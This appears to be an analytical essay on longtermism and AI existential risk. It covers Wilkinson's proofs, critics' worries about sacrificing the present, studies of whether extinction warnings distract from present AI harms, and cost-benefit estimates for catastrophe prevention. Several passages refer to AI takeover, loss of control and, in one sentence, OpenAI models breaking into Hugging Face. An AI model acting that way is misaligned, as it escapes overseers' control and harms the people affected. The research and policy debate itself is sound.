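The better future and the rearranged outcome each contain two great lives and one okay life, so they are equally good if it does not matter who has which life. The rearranged outcome has the same people as the better present and is better for Ben and worse for nobody, so it is better overall. The better future is therefore also better than the better present.

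A critic can reply that it does matter who has which life, because Ann exists whatever we do. Wilkinson expects this reply and replaces the assumption that it doesn't matter with a weaker one, that we can always compare two outcomes containing the same number of people. He then arranges three outcomes in a circle, so that each relates to the next as a better present relates to a better future. Someone who never ranks the better future higher has to call all three equally good, but improving one person's life in one of them then produces a contradiction.

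The critic could instead say that we cannot compare some of these outcomes. That is probably the easiest reply, but it does not put the present first, because if two outcomes are incomparable, neither is better.

Wilkinson extends the argument to a future-oriented project that has only one chance in 1,000 of working. Suppose future people would otherwise have great lives, but we could give them a 0.1% chance of fantastic lives and a 99.9% chance of okay ones. If a fantastic life is good enough, the gamble has a higher expected value for each of them, and people alive now lose nothing. Someone who thinks the gamble is no better must deny either that a change is an improvement when it is better for everyone it affects, or that a higher expected value makes the gamble better for them. Wilkinson shows that some aversion to risk does not avoid the problem, unless the critic is as timid about each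 person's life as someone who refuses one of the devil's swaps however large the prize.

These are real drawbacks, but the proofs have limits. In each proof, the worse outcome contains some future people, so someone could accept everything above and still think nothing would be lost if there were no future people. The proofs show only that some possible future would be good enough to outweigh the present, and they leave open whether ours is. Wilkinson concludes that critics should argue about the facts, as Thorstad and Tarsney do. The proofs also don't refute Curran or Mogensen, who can accept that one future is better and still deny that we owe it to anyone to bring it about.

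### Could the doctrine justify sacrificing the present?

The philosopher Karl Popper warned against political movements that ask people to suffer for an ideal society. In his essay "Utopia and Violence", he urged readers to work against concrete evils and wrote that "no generation must be sacrificed for the sake of future generations". In *Against longtermism* (2020), Vaden Masrani, then a graduate student in machine learning, used Popper's warning to criticize Greaves and MacAskill. He objected that they tell people to ignore the effects of their actions over the next 100 to 1,000 years, and he thought this would encourage people to treat each other "with careless disregard for the next one thousand years, forever".

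Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, makes a harsher version of the charge in essays for *Aeon* and *Current Affairs*. Torres fears that people who believe in an almost infinitely valuable future could excuse terrible acts to reach it, as earlier utopian movements did. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, a review on the philosopher Rupert Read's website, warns that radical longtermism would be very dangerous if powerful people took it literally.

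*A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, a later essay that draws on both Masrani and Torres, illustrates the critics' worry by calculating how much strong longtermists should be willing to pay to reduce extinction risk. If 10²⁴ people are still to come, cutting that risk by about one in 200 trillion would be worth the entire annual output of the United States. People alive now might also have to accept new dangers. Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* suggests that giving great weight to future people could make us feel obliged to pursue gene editing that might benefit them, while those who put living people first might restrict the research more tightly.

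Greaves and MacAskill deny that their argument would justify atrocities. They argue that even if the French Revolution made the world more liberal and democratic in the long run, this would not justify the guillotine, because constraints against killing are absolute or close to it, and because there is almost always another way to achieve a similar amount of long-term good. France, for example, could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror.

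The second reason depends on the facts of each case, so longtermists have to rely mainly on the first. Chappell notes that on moderate views, high enough stakes can override even the most serious constraints. Stakes of 10²⁴ lives may be high enough. A longtermist who wants to rule out atrocities therefore needs constraints that are almost absolute, or a strong rule against trusting anyone who claims that an atrocity would save the future.

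Some readers who reject Masrani's conclusion share part of his concern. Freitas-Groff (2020), in *Expected Utility and the Case Against Strong Longtermism [Technical]*, agrees that we should avoid utopianism but thinks Masrani is wrong about expected value. MichaelA (2021), in *Thoughts on "A case against strong longtermism" (Masrani)*, disputes that longtermism would overlook the people alive at the time "forever". MichaelA argues that as civilization grows towards its physical limits, those people will make up a larger share of all present and future people, so the case for overlooking them will weaken. But MichaelA accepts that the best option for the far future could plausibly leave people worse off in the near future.

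In *The New Moral Mathematics*, Setiya grants that effective altruists practise a "bounded altruism" that respects other people's rights. Longtermists mostly propose tracking asteroids, preparing for pandemics and making AI safer, which is far from tyranny. Greaves and MacAskill even exclude from their calculations options that would harm the near future on balance.

These replies are better at ruling out atrocities than neglect. A donor who leaves children to die of malaria does not kill them, so respect for rights does not forbid it. Popper was also concerned about people whose suffering others ignore. At present the sums are small, and on Greaves and Tarsney's figures even a tenfold increase would leave 99.99% of the world's income for everything else. But strong longtermism does not itself limit spending to that level, so someone who accepts it needs another reason to stop there, such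 as falling returns or a duty to people alive now.

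## Does concern about catastrophe draw attention and money from present harms?

Strong longtermism may permit people to neglect present suffering, but whether concern about catastrophe has caused such neglect is a separate question. Critics who make the distraction claim say that attention to speculative catastrophes has reduced the attention, money or regulation that goes to present harms. This causal claim could be true of one country, funder or year and false of another.

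A $100 donation to an asteroid search takes money from bednets only if the donor would otherwise have given it to bednets rather than, say, spent it on dinner. Greaves and Tarsney suppose that the world spends about $1 billion a year on existential risk. If all of that would otherwise have bought bednets, at $4,100 per life saved, about 240,000 fewer lives are saved each year. The true number is presumably between zero and 240,000, but hardly anyone has tried to estimate it. Coefficient Giving, which funds both causes, must sometimes choose between them.

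Researchers have studied the distraction claim almost only for AI. Their studies cover present harms such as biased hiring software, faked videos and lost jobs, so the results may not apply to other present harms, such as malaria.

### How one danger might crowd out another

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". Many leading AI scientists and company heads signed it. That July, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues replied in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that making this a priority would have a downside. Three of the four authors are academics in Montreal, and the other is a vice president at Google.

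They argue that a government can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose what to support. People also take cues from each other about what to worry about, so one frightening subject can dominate a debate. Rules written with a runaway superintelligence in mind may also work badly for other problems. For example, restricting the release of models that anyone can download might keep a dangerous system from spreading, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

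Richards and his co-authors want some research on extinction to continue, and object only to making it one of society's highest priorities. They point out that society already takes this approach to asteroids, spending relatively little on deflecting them because other problems are more pressing.

They also claim that putting existential risk first may weaken work on known harms, but that putting known harms first would not weaken work on existential risk. Their reason seems to be that dealing with known harms, such as AI that manipulates people, would also block some routes to extinction. That may be true of manipulation, but if attention is finite, time spent on biased hiring software still takes time away from work on runaway AI.

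Gebru and Torres's accusation is more about power than about limited time. Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Émile Torres is the former longtermist who compared the movement to earlier utopian ones. In a 2024 paper, they trace the effort to build AI with general, human-like abilities to a group of ideologies that includes longtermism, and trace those ideologies to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the resulting systems harm marginalized groups and centralize power, while the movement uses the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

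Richards and his co-authors, by contrast, think most people who warn of catastrophe are sincere and have not considered the side effects. The two accusations need different evidence. If Gebru and Torres are right, we should find companies that escaped rules or lawsuits by talking about safety. If Richards and his co-authors are right, present harms could get less attention and money even where nobody gains from it. The dispute also takes up some of the critics' own attention. According to TIME, Gebru's institute divides its work between the industry's poorly paid workers and the ideologies of the people building general AI.

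The most careful reconstruction of the claim comes from Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They drew on press interviews, an editorial in the journal *Nature* and a blog post by David Thorstad, who also thinks that talk of AI extinction threatens to distract from near-term harms. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that does not exist yet.
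2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms that AI causes today.
3. So it distracts from those harms.

For each effect, Swoboda and his co-authors ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this than such talk, and could also explain why more people began to worry about extinction. Tobacco and energy executives also had great influence over policy, while usually playing risks down. As for companies steering the discussion, present harms can still embarrass a company into acting. In 2024, Google took an image generator offline because of its biased and historically inaccurate pictures, which its chief executive called unacceptable.

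They conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs are likely. They are right that its supporters have given little evidence. But they mostly offer other possible explanations, which do not rule out that talk of extinction also had an effect. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, so he has a stake in the answer, as Gebru does.

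Talk of extinction might divert public concern, news coverage, research money and regulation, among other things, from present harms. It could divert one of these without affecting the others.

### Do warnings about extinction make people care less about other harms?

The most direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), in which two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants either saw no headlines, as a control, or read five headlines with short opening texts on one of three subjects: AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the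 results.

The first study, in February 2024, recruited 3,000 Americans and asked how capable AI was of causing various harms. The second, in May, recruited 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons and asked how likely each harm was within ten years and how great its impact would be. The third, in June, asked 4,800 Americans all of these questions. The table gives the main effects of reading the headlines about existential risk.

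| What participants rated | Scale | Study | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms | 1–5 | 1 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 1–5 | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | 1 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 1–5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
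| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

(Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if every one were false, three or four would probably pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by luck, and the adjusted p-values allow for this.)

The headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen, but most rose slightly or barely changed. The exception is the impact rating in the second study, which fell by 0.42 points and narrowly missed the threshold. The third study found a small rise instead, with a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as the earlier one is unlikely. However, half of the participants in the second study were British and none in the third were, so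 Britons may have reacted differently.

Participants also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of both about equally, which is surprising because an existential harm could end humanity. Perhaps people give any serious problem a high score. If so, the impact scale would be a poor way to detect a change in priorities.

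Hoes and Gilardi state flatly in their title that talk of existential risk does not distract from immediate harms. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites their study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes says more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

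The cautious wording fits the evidence better. The participants read five headlines once, which is very different from years of news coverage. They could also rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a funder cannot spend the same dollar on both. And the experiments took place two years before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. A story about losing control of AI can now describe something that has already happened, so readers might respond to it differently.

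Warnings of extinction may not hold people's attention long enough to push out other worries. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for advocacy groups, argue that such warnings have not led to lasting public action. They find that people become more concerned about AI when they hear about lost jobs, unstable relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigners who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms too.

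### News coverage and internet searches

Extinction received a great deal of coverage in 2023. Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, say that much of the English-language press amplified the catastrophic story throughout the year. Showing that this displaced coverage of present harms would also require evidence that newspapers ran fewer stories about bias or surveillance than they otherwise would have.

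Counting articles that mention extinction would not be enough to show whether concern about it draws attention from present harms, because some of those articles attacked that concern. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, cites the editors' call to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. A week later, the *Washington Post* ran a similarly dismissive piece.

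Internet searches are a rough measure of public attention. Swoboda and his co-authors rely on a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald of whether that spring's burst of interest in extinction had reduced interest in current harms. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose afterwards. When Grunewald tried to adjust for the growing interest in AI as a whole, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, tended to rise with searches about existential risk, while searches about copyright tended to fall. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

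Grunewald considered this weak evidence, because other events could have affected several kinds of search at once. Copyright is also a much wider subject than AI. The analysis covers only the first months after the alarm, so it can rule out a sudden collapse of interest in present harms but not a slow decline after that.

### What researchers worry about and who gets the grants

Fear of extinction does not seem to have taken over AI research. In June and July 2024, a team at University College London asked researchers who had published AI papers what one thing worried them most about the technology. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first at 11%, followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%). About 4.5% named bias.

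Karanam, the team member who sorted most of the answers, warns that the 3% figure leaves out others who worried about controlling advanced AI. Another 4% gave answers about control or about aligning AI with human values, and 1% feared that people would lose their power or purpose. Even if these three groups don't overlap, they make up less than 9% of the answers.

The team invited nearly 100,000 people and received 4,260 usable responses, or about 4%. The team's reported response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey. People with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to reply. The question also forced respondents to choose a single worry. A researcher who gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, the median answer in the survey that Greaves and MacAskill cite, could still worry most about misinformation.

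O'Donovan and his co-authors use the result to argue that the press and policymakers give existential risk far more prominence than researchers do. That seems right for 2024. The result also suggests that this prominence had not changed most researchers' priorities, which counts somewhat against the distraction claim. But the survey asked what researchers worried about, not what they worked on or who funded that work.

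*The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (Karthikeyan and Boudourides, 2026) does look at money. It compares research on whether AI systems could deserve moral concern or rights with research on reducing algorithmic bias. It does not study extinction, so its results bear more directly on Birhane and van Dijk's complaint about the time ethicists spend on robot rights.

| | Robot rights and moral status | Reducing bias |
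|---|---|---|
| Publications | 9,694 | 8,769 |
| Separate grants | 1,384 | 3,808 |
| Related policy documents | 136 | 902 |
| Grants per 100 publications | 14 | 43 |
| Policy documents per 100 publications | 1.4 | 10.3 |

Per publication, research on bias received about three times as many grants as research on the speculative subject and had more than seven times as many related policy documents. By these measures, funders and governments gave much more attention to the present harm.

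Karthikeyan and Boudourides nevertheless see a "blind spot", because scholars publish about as much on robot rights as on bias, even though the harms of bias are well documented. That is a reasonable complaint about what scholars write, but it is hard to reconcile with their own suggestion elsewhere in the paper that work on harms to people is comparatively underfunded. They also say that the figures do not show one subject displacing the other. Counting grants also does not measure their size.

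Grunewald looked at some individual grants. In 2021, the Ford Foundation, a large American charity, gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after the alarm about extinction had spread, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for Gebru's institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on current harms.

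These groups clearly did not lose their funding, but they might have received even more without the alarm, because ChatGPT had drawn money and attention to almost every question about AI. If spending on present harms rises from $10 million to $15 million while spending on existential risk rises from $5 million to $30 million, the share going to present harms falls from two-thirds to one-third, even though the amount grows by half. Concern about existential risk has taken money from work on present harms only if that work would otherwise have received more than $15 million, which cannot be determined from the totals or the shares.

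### Laws and official agendas

The distraction claim is most plausible for institutions, because a parliament or regulator has limited time. Domínguez Hernández and his co-authors reviewed 167 papers on the risks and harms of large AI models and sorted them into 14 categories, including discrimination and misinformation. They argue that governments put speculative catastrophes first and largely overlooked this work, both at the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023 and in the Hiroshima process, the G7's talks on AI.

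Grunewald agreed that the summit was some evidence of crowding out. Three of its four discussions of risk covered subjects related to catastrophe, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. But the organizers said other international talks and national governments were already dealing with these last problems. Also, without the fear of catastrophe, the British government might have held a summit on discrimination, or it might have held no summit at all.

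Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) go further and argue that the story of catastrophic AI is creating "political lock-in". The worry is that early decisions are hard to reverse. If a government sets up an agency to prevent catastrophes, the agency hires experts on catastrophes, and those experts then help to decide which risks later laws and budgets should address. The three researchers reviewed 81 papers on existential risk from AI and concluded that most of the futures in them were closer to Brock's "wishful worries" than to anything policymakers should put first. (They cite "Our Censors, Ourselves" as the source of the phrase, which confirms where Brock used it.)

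Their examples of lock-in vary in strength. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning in a speech to the European Parliament. But the speech had no legal force, and the EU's AI Act still banned emotion recognition at work and in schools. A better example is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his warnings about AI. In 2024 he was appointed chair of a group helping to write the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gave him real influence over the rules. To know whether present harms got less attention as a result, we would have to compare the code with what another chair would have produced.

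Bareis and his co-authors also cite California's SB 1047, a bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft. It would have required safety tests for powerful models and made companies liable for catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it did not address the risks from smaller models, but signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes. SB 1047 still took up the time of legislators and their staff, and nobody knows how they would otherwise have spent it.

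Their claim that investors such as Marc Andreessen helped make existential risk central to American policy is much less convincing, because Andreessen has publicly dismissed the idea that AI will kill everyone.

Other official documents suggest that lawmakers could attend to both concerns. Swoboda and his co-authors point out that President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so it is evidence of the government's priorities at the time, not of current protections. A committee of the UK House of Lords even endorsed the distraction claim. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from cyber attacks, terrorist content and other immediate problems. The article adds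 that a focus on immediate harms can also overlook problems in poorer countries, such as misinformation in Kenya.

Survey experiments like Hoes and Gilardi's cannot detect displacement inside an institution, because it can happen without anyone becoming less concerned about present harms. For example, the members of a parliamentary committee might all rate their concern about extinction and about biased hiring software as eight out of ten. If the committee can hold ten hearings a year and devotes six to extinction, at most four are left for hiring software, even if the members' ratings stay the same.

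Researchers would have to track hearings, staff hours and budgets to find out whether this happens. They could compare legislatures where warnings of extinction received a lot of attention with similar legislatures where the warnings received little, before and after May 2023. Minutes showing that officials dropped a rule on hiring software to make time for one on bioweapons would be stronger evidence. The same records might instead show that the warnings helped, for instance if a law first proposed in response to them ended up including a section on discrimination.

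For malaria, the test could be simpler. Someone could ask donors who now fund work on extinction what they used to support, and check their answers against their giving records. Displacement would be clear if a donor had cancelled a gift to a bednet charity to fund AI research, but unlikely if the donor had never given to charity before.

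## Is preventing catastrophe worthwhile for people alive today alone?

People who give no weight to future people still have a reason to prevent a nuclear war or an engineered plague, because either might kill them. In *"Long-termism" vs. "existential risk"*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) noticed that effective altruists were presenting more and more of their work as longtermism. He thought this was an inefficient way to make people worry about something that could soon "kill them and everyone they know".

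If the danger to living people is reason enough to act, a donor or government doesn't need to settle most of the dispute about the far future. Whether that danger is enough depends on the size of the risk, the cost of reducing it, and what else the money could buy.

### The cost-benefit argument

Shulman and Thornley (2024), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, make the most detailed case. They ask what the American government should spend if it cared only about Americans and used the method it already applies to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people.

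Shulman and Thornley take their risk estimates mainly from Toby Ord. Over the next hundred years, Ord gives a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance from an engineered pandemic, and a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of escaping all three is 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. That leaves a 17% risk over the century, or 1.85% in each decade if the danger is constant. A catastrophe would kill at least five billion of the world's nine billion people, so an American has about a 1% chance of being killed by one in the next ten years. Shulman and Thornley put this at about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

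They say the government could develop vaccines for the families of viruses most likely to cause pandemics, make laboratories safer, monitor wastewater for new pathogens, take nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert and pay for research on AI safety. Their itemized costs total about $320 billion over ten years, which they round up to $400 billion. Nearly all of the money would go on pandemics, with about $10 billion each for nuclear war and AI.

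Shulman and Thornley estimate that the whole package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They have no data for this figure. They ask readers to imagine many worlds that all fit what we know about our own, and think the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them.

To put a price on the benefit, they use the value of a statistical life. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $700 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $7 million to save one life on average, so the value of a statistical life is $7 million. (American agencies mostly work it out from the extra wages that people demand for dangerous jobs.) The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Shulman and Thornley take the lowest figure and calculate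 as follows:

1. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points cuts each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points.
2. Among 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the government pays at the start, the benefit arrives only after ten years and the discount rate is 7% a year, the benefit is worth $646 billion today.

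The package's benefit exceeds its $400 billion cost. About 80% of that benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package is worth buying even for a voter who doesn't care about anyone born later. On assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more realistic (a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

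They have a stronger argument for the pandemic measures, though they give it only in a footnote. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would then be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost. Pandemics this bad have come about once a century, so the measures would need to prevent only one in five to achieve that reduction. This argument doesn't require guessing the odds of an unprecedented plague, although "once a century" is itself an estimate from very few cases.

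### A government's standard and a donor's

A government that values an American life at $7 million can approve measures that a donor should reject, because the donor can save a child with bednets for about $4,000. For example, if the package lowers the risk of an event that would kill five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, it saves an expected five million lives worldwide, at $80,000 each. If it lowers the risk by 0.5 points, each life costs $16,000, still four times as much as with bednets. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* objects to using the government's standard on these grounds, since effective altruists are looking for the best way to do good anywhere in the world.

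The table below makes the same comparison for the three projects that Greaves and MacAskill priced. The last two columns were calculated for this report and are not published estimates. They use Greaves and MacAskill's costs and risk reductions but count only the eight billion people alive now. The final row is a hypothetical measure exactly as cost-effective as bednets.

| Measure | Cost | Cut in extinction risk | Living people saved, in expectation | Cost per life |
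|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid search | $1.2 billion | 1 in 300 billion | 0.03 | $45 billion |
| Pandemic programme | $250 billion | 1 in 2.2 million | 3,600 | $69 million |
| AI safety research | $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| Hypothetical measure | $32 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | $4,000 |

A donor can justify paying for the asteroid search telescope only by counting future people. If only people alive today count, the search would cost $450 million per life saved, even if every large impact, rather than one in a hundred, killed everyone.

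The pandemic figure makes the programme look less effective than it is, because the table leaves out deaths in pandemics that humanity survives, and such pandemics are much more likely than ones that cause extinction. But to match nets, the programme would have to prevent 62.5 million deaths, roughly nine times the official worldwide toll of COVID-19.

AI safety research costs about three times as much per life saved as bednets, and a different risk estimate could easily make it the cheaper option. Greaves and MacAskill assumed a 0.1% risk and supposed that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of it. If the risk is Ord's 10% and the money still removes a hundredth, the cost falls to $125 a life. For pandemics, *Prioritizing x-risks* calculates that replacing a risk of 1 in 22,000 with Ord's 3% lowers the cost per life from $69 million to about $104,000. That is still 26 times the cost of saving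 a life with bednets.

*Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* also gives more optimistic guesses of the cost per life saved: $375 for work on AI and $1,000 for work on pandemics, compared with $4,500 for global health. The pandemic guess assumes that a good programme would be about a hundred times as effective as the post's calculation implies. Because these numbers are so rough, the post concludes that anyone who puts preventing extinction far ahead of other causes probably has to care about future people. A commenter adds that later donations will achieve much less than the first billion dollars did, so bed nets might still be the cheaper way to save people alive today.

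Another reader points out that people alive today will gradually die of other causes. If they have about 40 years left on average, and a catastrophe is equally likely in any year of the coming century, only about 40% of them, on average, would still be alive when it happened. For a risk spread over a century, the prices in the table should therefore be about two and a half times higher. They should be higher still if we count years of life, because the people still alive would be old.

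### Is the danger "long-term"?

That correction hardly matters for a catastrophe that could happen soon. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Häggström (2024) proposes that people stop calling the risk of an AI takeover "long-term". In 2020 the most respected forecast put the median date for transformative AI about thirty years away. By 2024 many estimates had fallen below ten years, and he thinks calling something long-term is confusing when leading experts expect it may happen this decade. Paul Christiano's more recent warning covers only three years.

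Häggström is right about the date, but people also use the word to describe why the event matters. *Prioritizing x-risks* distinguishes influencing distant events from influencing nearer events for the sake of their lasting effects. A takeover in 2029 would be a near event, but most of what longtermists think it would destroy lies thousands of years later.

Häggström still accepts the longtermist argument but no longer likes to use it in public. He finds it roundabout and worries that it makes the problem sound less urgent than saying plainly that we and our loved ones could die within years. His approach is sound when the danger to living people is enough to justify the work. But when it isn't, as with the asteroid search, a campaigner who never mentions future people leaves out the real reason for doing the work.

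### How much would living people pay for safer AI?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Stanford economist Jones (2025) calculates that very large spending is justified even when he places no value on future generations. He values an American life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American output per head. He assumes that money can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. The figure rises to 29.5% if Americans also care about one future generation as large as their own.

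Nobody has measured how much risk the money would remove, so Jones ran ten million simulations with different values. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was nothing. This happens when the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. For example, if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1% and his other assumptions stay the same, Americans should spend nothing. Greaves and MacAskill used the same 0.1% and found AI research well worth funding, partly because they assumed each dollar would remove far more risk.

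Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that society should give up at least 10% of its consumption every year even on the AI scientist Yann LeCun's very low risk estimates. But this figure assumes that the spending would remove the danger completely, which no research programme can guarantee.

Counting only living people can also favour accepting a risk of catastrophe. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supposes that superintelligence could cure ageing and give people about 1,400 more years of life on average instead of 40. Launching it immediately would raise their life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is about 40 years. If it added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be one in three. If safety work reduces the danger over time, Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually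 less than ten years.

In a discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom says he would not, all things considered, endorse this way of valuing outcomes. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, replies that most people would refuse such a gamble if asked. He adds that he cares about future generations, a preference Bostrom's analysis leaves out. He thinks nobody should launch a superintelligence without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

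Bostrom's calculation counts against long delays, but it makes safety research more valuable. If a successful launch would give each person 1,400 years, cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth 14 years to each of them, compared with about five months if they have only 40 years to lose.

### How reliable are the risk estimates?

No event has ever killed five billion people, so Shulman and Thornley cannot base their risk estimates on the historical record. They point to near misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, laboratory leaks and the speed of progress in AI, and they think it would be reckless to put the chance of nuclear war this century below 1%. These are good reasons to reject a figure of zero, but they are not enough to determine whether the total is 17% or 2%. Shulman and Thornley admit that their AI estimates are the most speculative, and they mention that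 AI researchers in one survey gave implausibly different answers to slightly different versions of the questions.

Forecasters who study the same danger can disagree widely. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) examines whether scientific progress is still worthwhile if it makes new biological disasters possible. It uses forecasts from a tournament between specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. The extra mortality that best fits their forecasts ranges from 0.002% to 0.04%, a twentyfold spread. Even the top of that range is well below the 0.12% at which the harm would cancel out the benefits of science.

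Shulman and Thornley reply that their estimates need not be accurate, because it is often enough for the risk to exceed some low value. On their most cautious assumptions, the $400 billion package breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.062 percentage points, which is only 3% of the 1.85% risk they estimate for the decade. But if the true risk is a tenth as large, the package would have to remove a third of it, which is much harder to believe of better laboratories and $10 billion of AI research.

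### Less than strong longtermists would ask for

Even if the risks are as high as Ord thinks, cost-benefit analysis justifies much less spending than strong longtermism does. Shulman and Thornley regard this as an advantage. A strongly longtermist government might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from risky technologies, or build sealed underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilization. It might cut pensions, medical care and the arts to fund these projects, and voters would soon remove that government. Under cost-benefit analysis, the United States would not pay $1 trillion alone to reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, because on cautious figures that reduction is worth only $646 billion to Americans. Several countries could reasonably share the cost.

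Shulman and Thornley nevertheless claim that governments would reduce existential risk by almost as much this way. Many of the best measures for protecting humanity's future also save living people cheaply, so governments would adopt those first, and later measures would reduce the risk by less. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and monitoring wastewater would halve the second. Whichever measure a government adopts first removes half a percentage point of risk, and the other then removes only a quarter of a point.

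"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" gives longtermism a limited role in decisions about refuges, large shelters where a few people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Refuges would save hardly anyone alive today, so an ordinary cost-benefit test gives little reason to build them. But governments can also count what citizens would pay to act on their moral beliefs. If Americans would give an average of $5 each a year for the sake of humanity's future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

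Longtermists would then have to persuade people to care more. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% among people prompted to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% among people asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

Shulman and Thornley also want longtermists to promise not to lobby governments, even privately, for more than citizens are willing to pay. Otherwise people may fear that longtermists would sacrifice them if given the power. But keeping that promise could do great harm by a strong longtermist's own reckoning. If 10²⁴ people are still to come, and voters reject a measure that would cut the risk of extinction by one in a million, the expected loss is 10¹⁸ lives.

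## Where can the same work serve both, and where must someone choose?

Checking wastewater for new viruses can give a government an early warning that helps both living citizens and their distant descendants, so it does not have to choose between them. If most useful work were like this, a donor would not need to settle the argument about the far future. Several researchers have made that case for AI, where people who study present harms and people who fear catastrophe often treat each other as rivals.

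Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, call the split between the two concerns a mistake. The policies and research habits that people adopt for today's AI may still shape how they handle far more powerful systems, so anyone who fears those systems has a reason to care about today's policies and habits. People who work on privacy or bias could use forecasts from long-term risk research to prepare for problems before they arrive.

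### Four differences under one label

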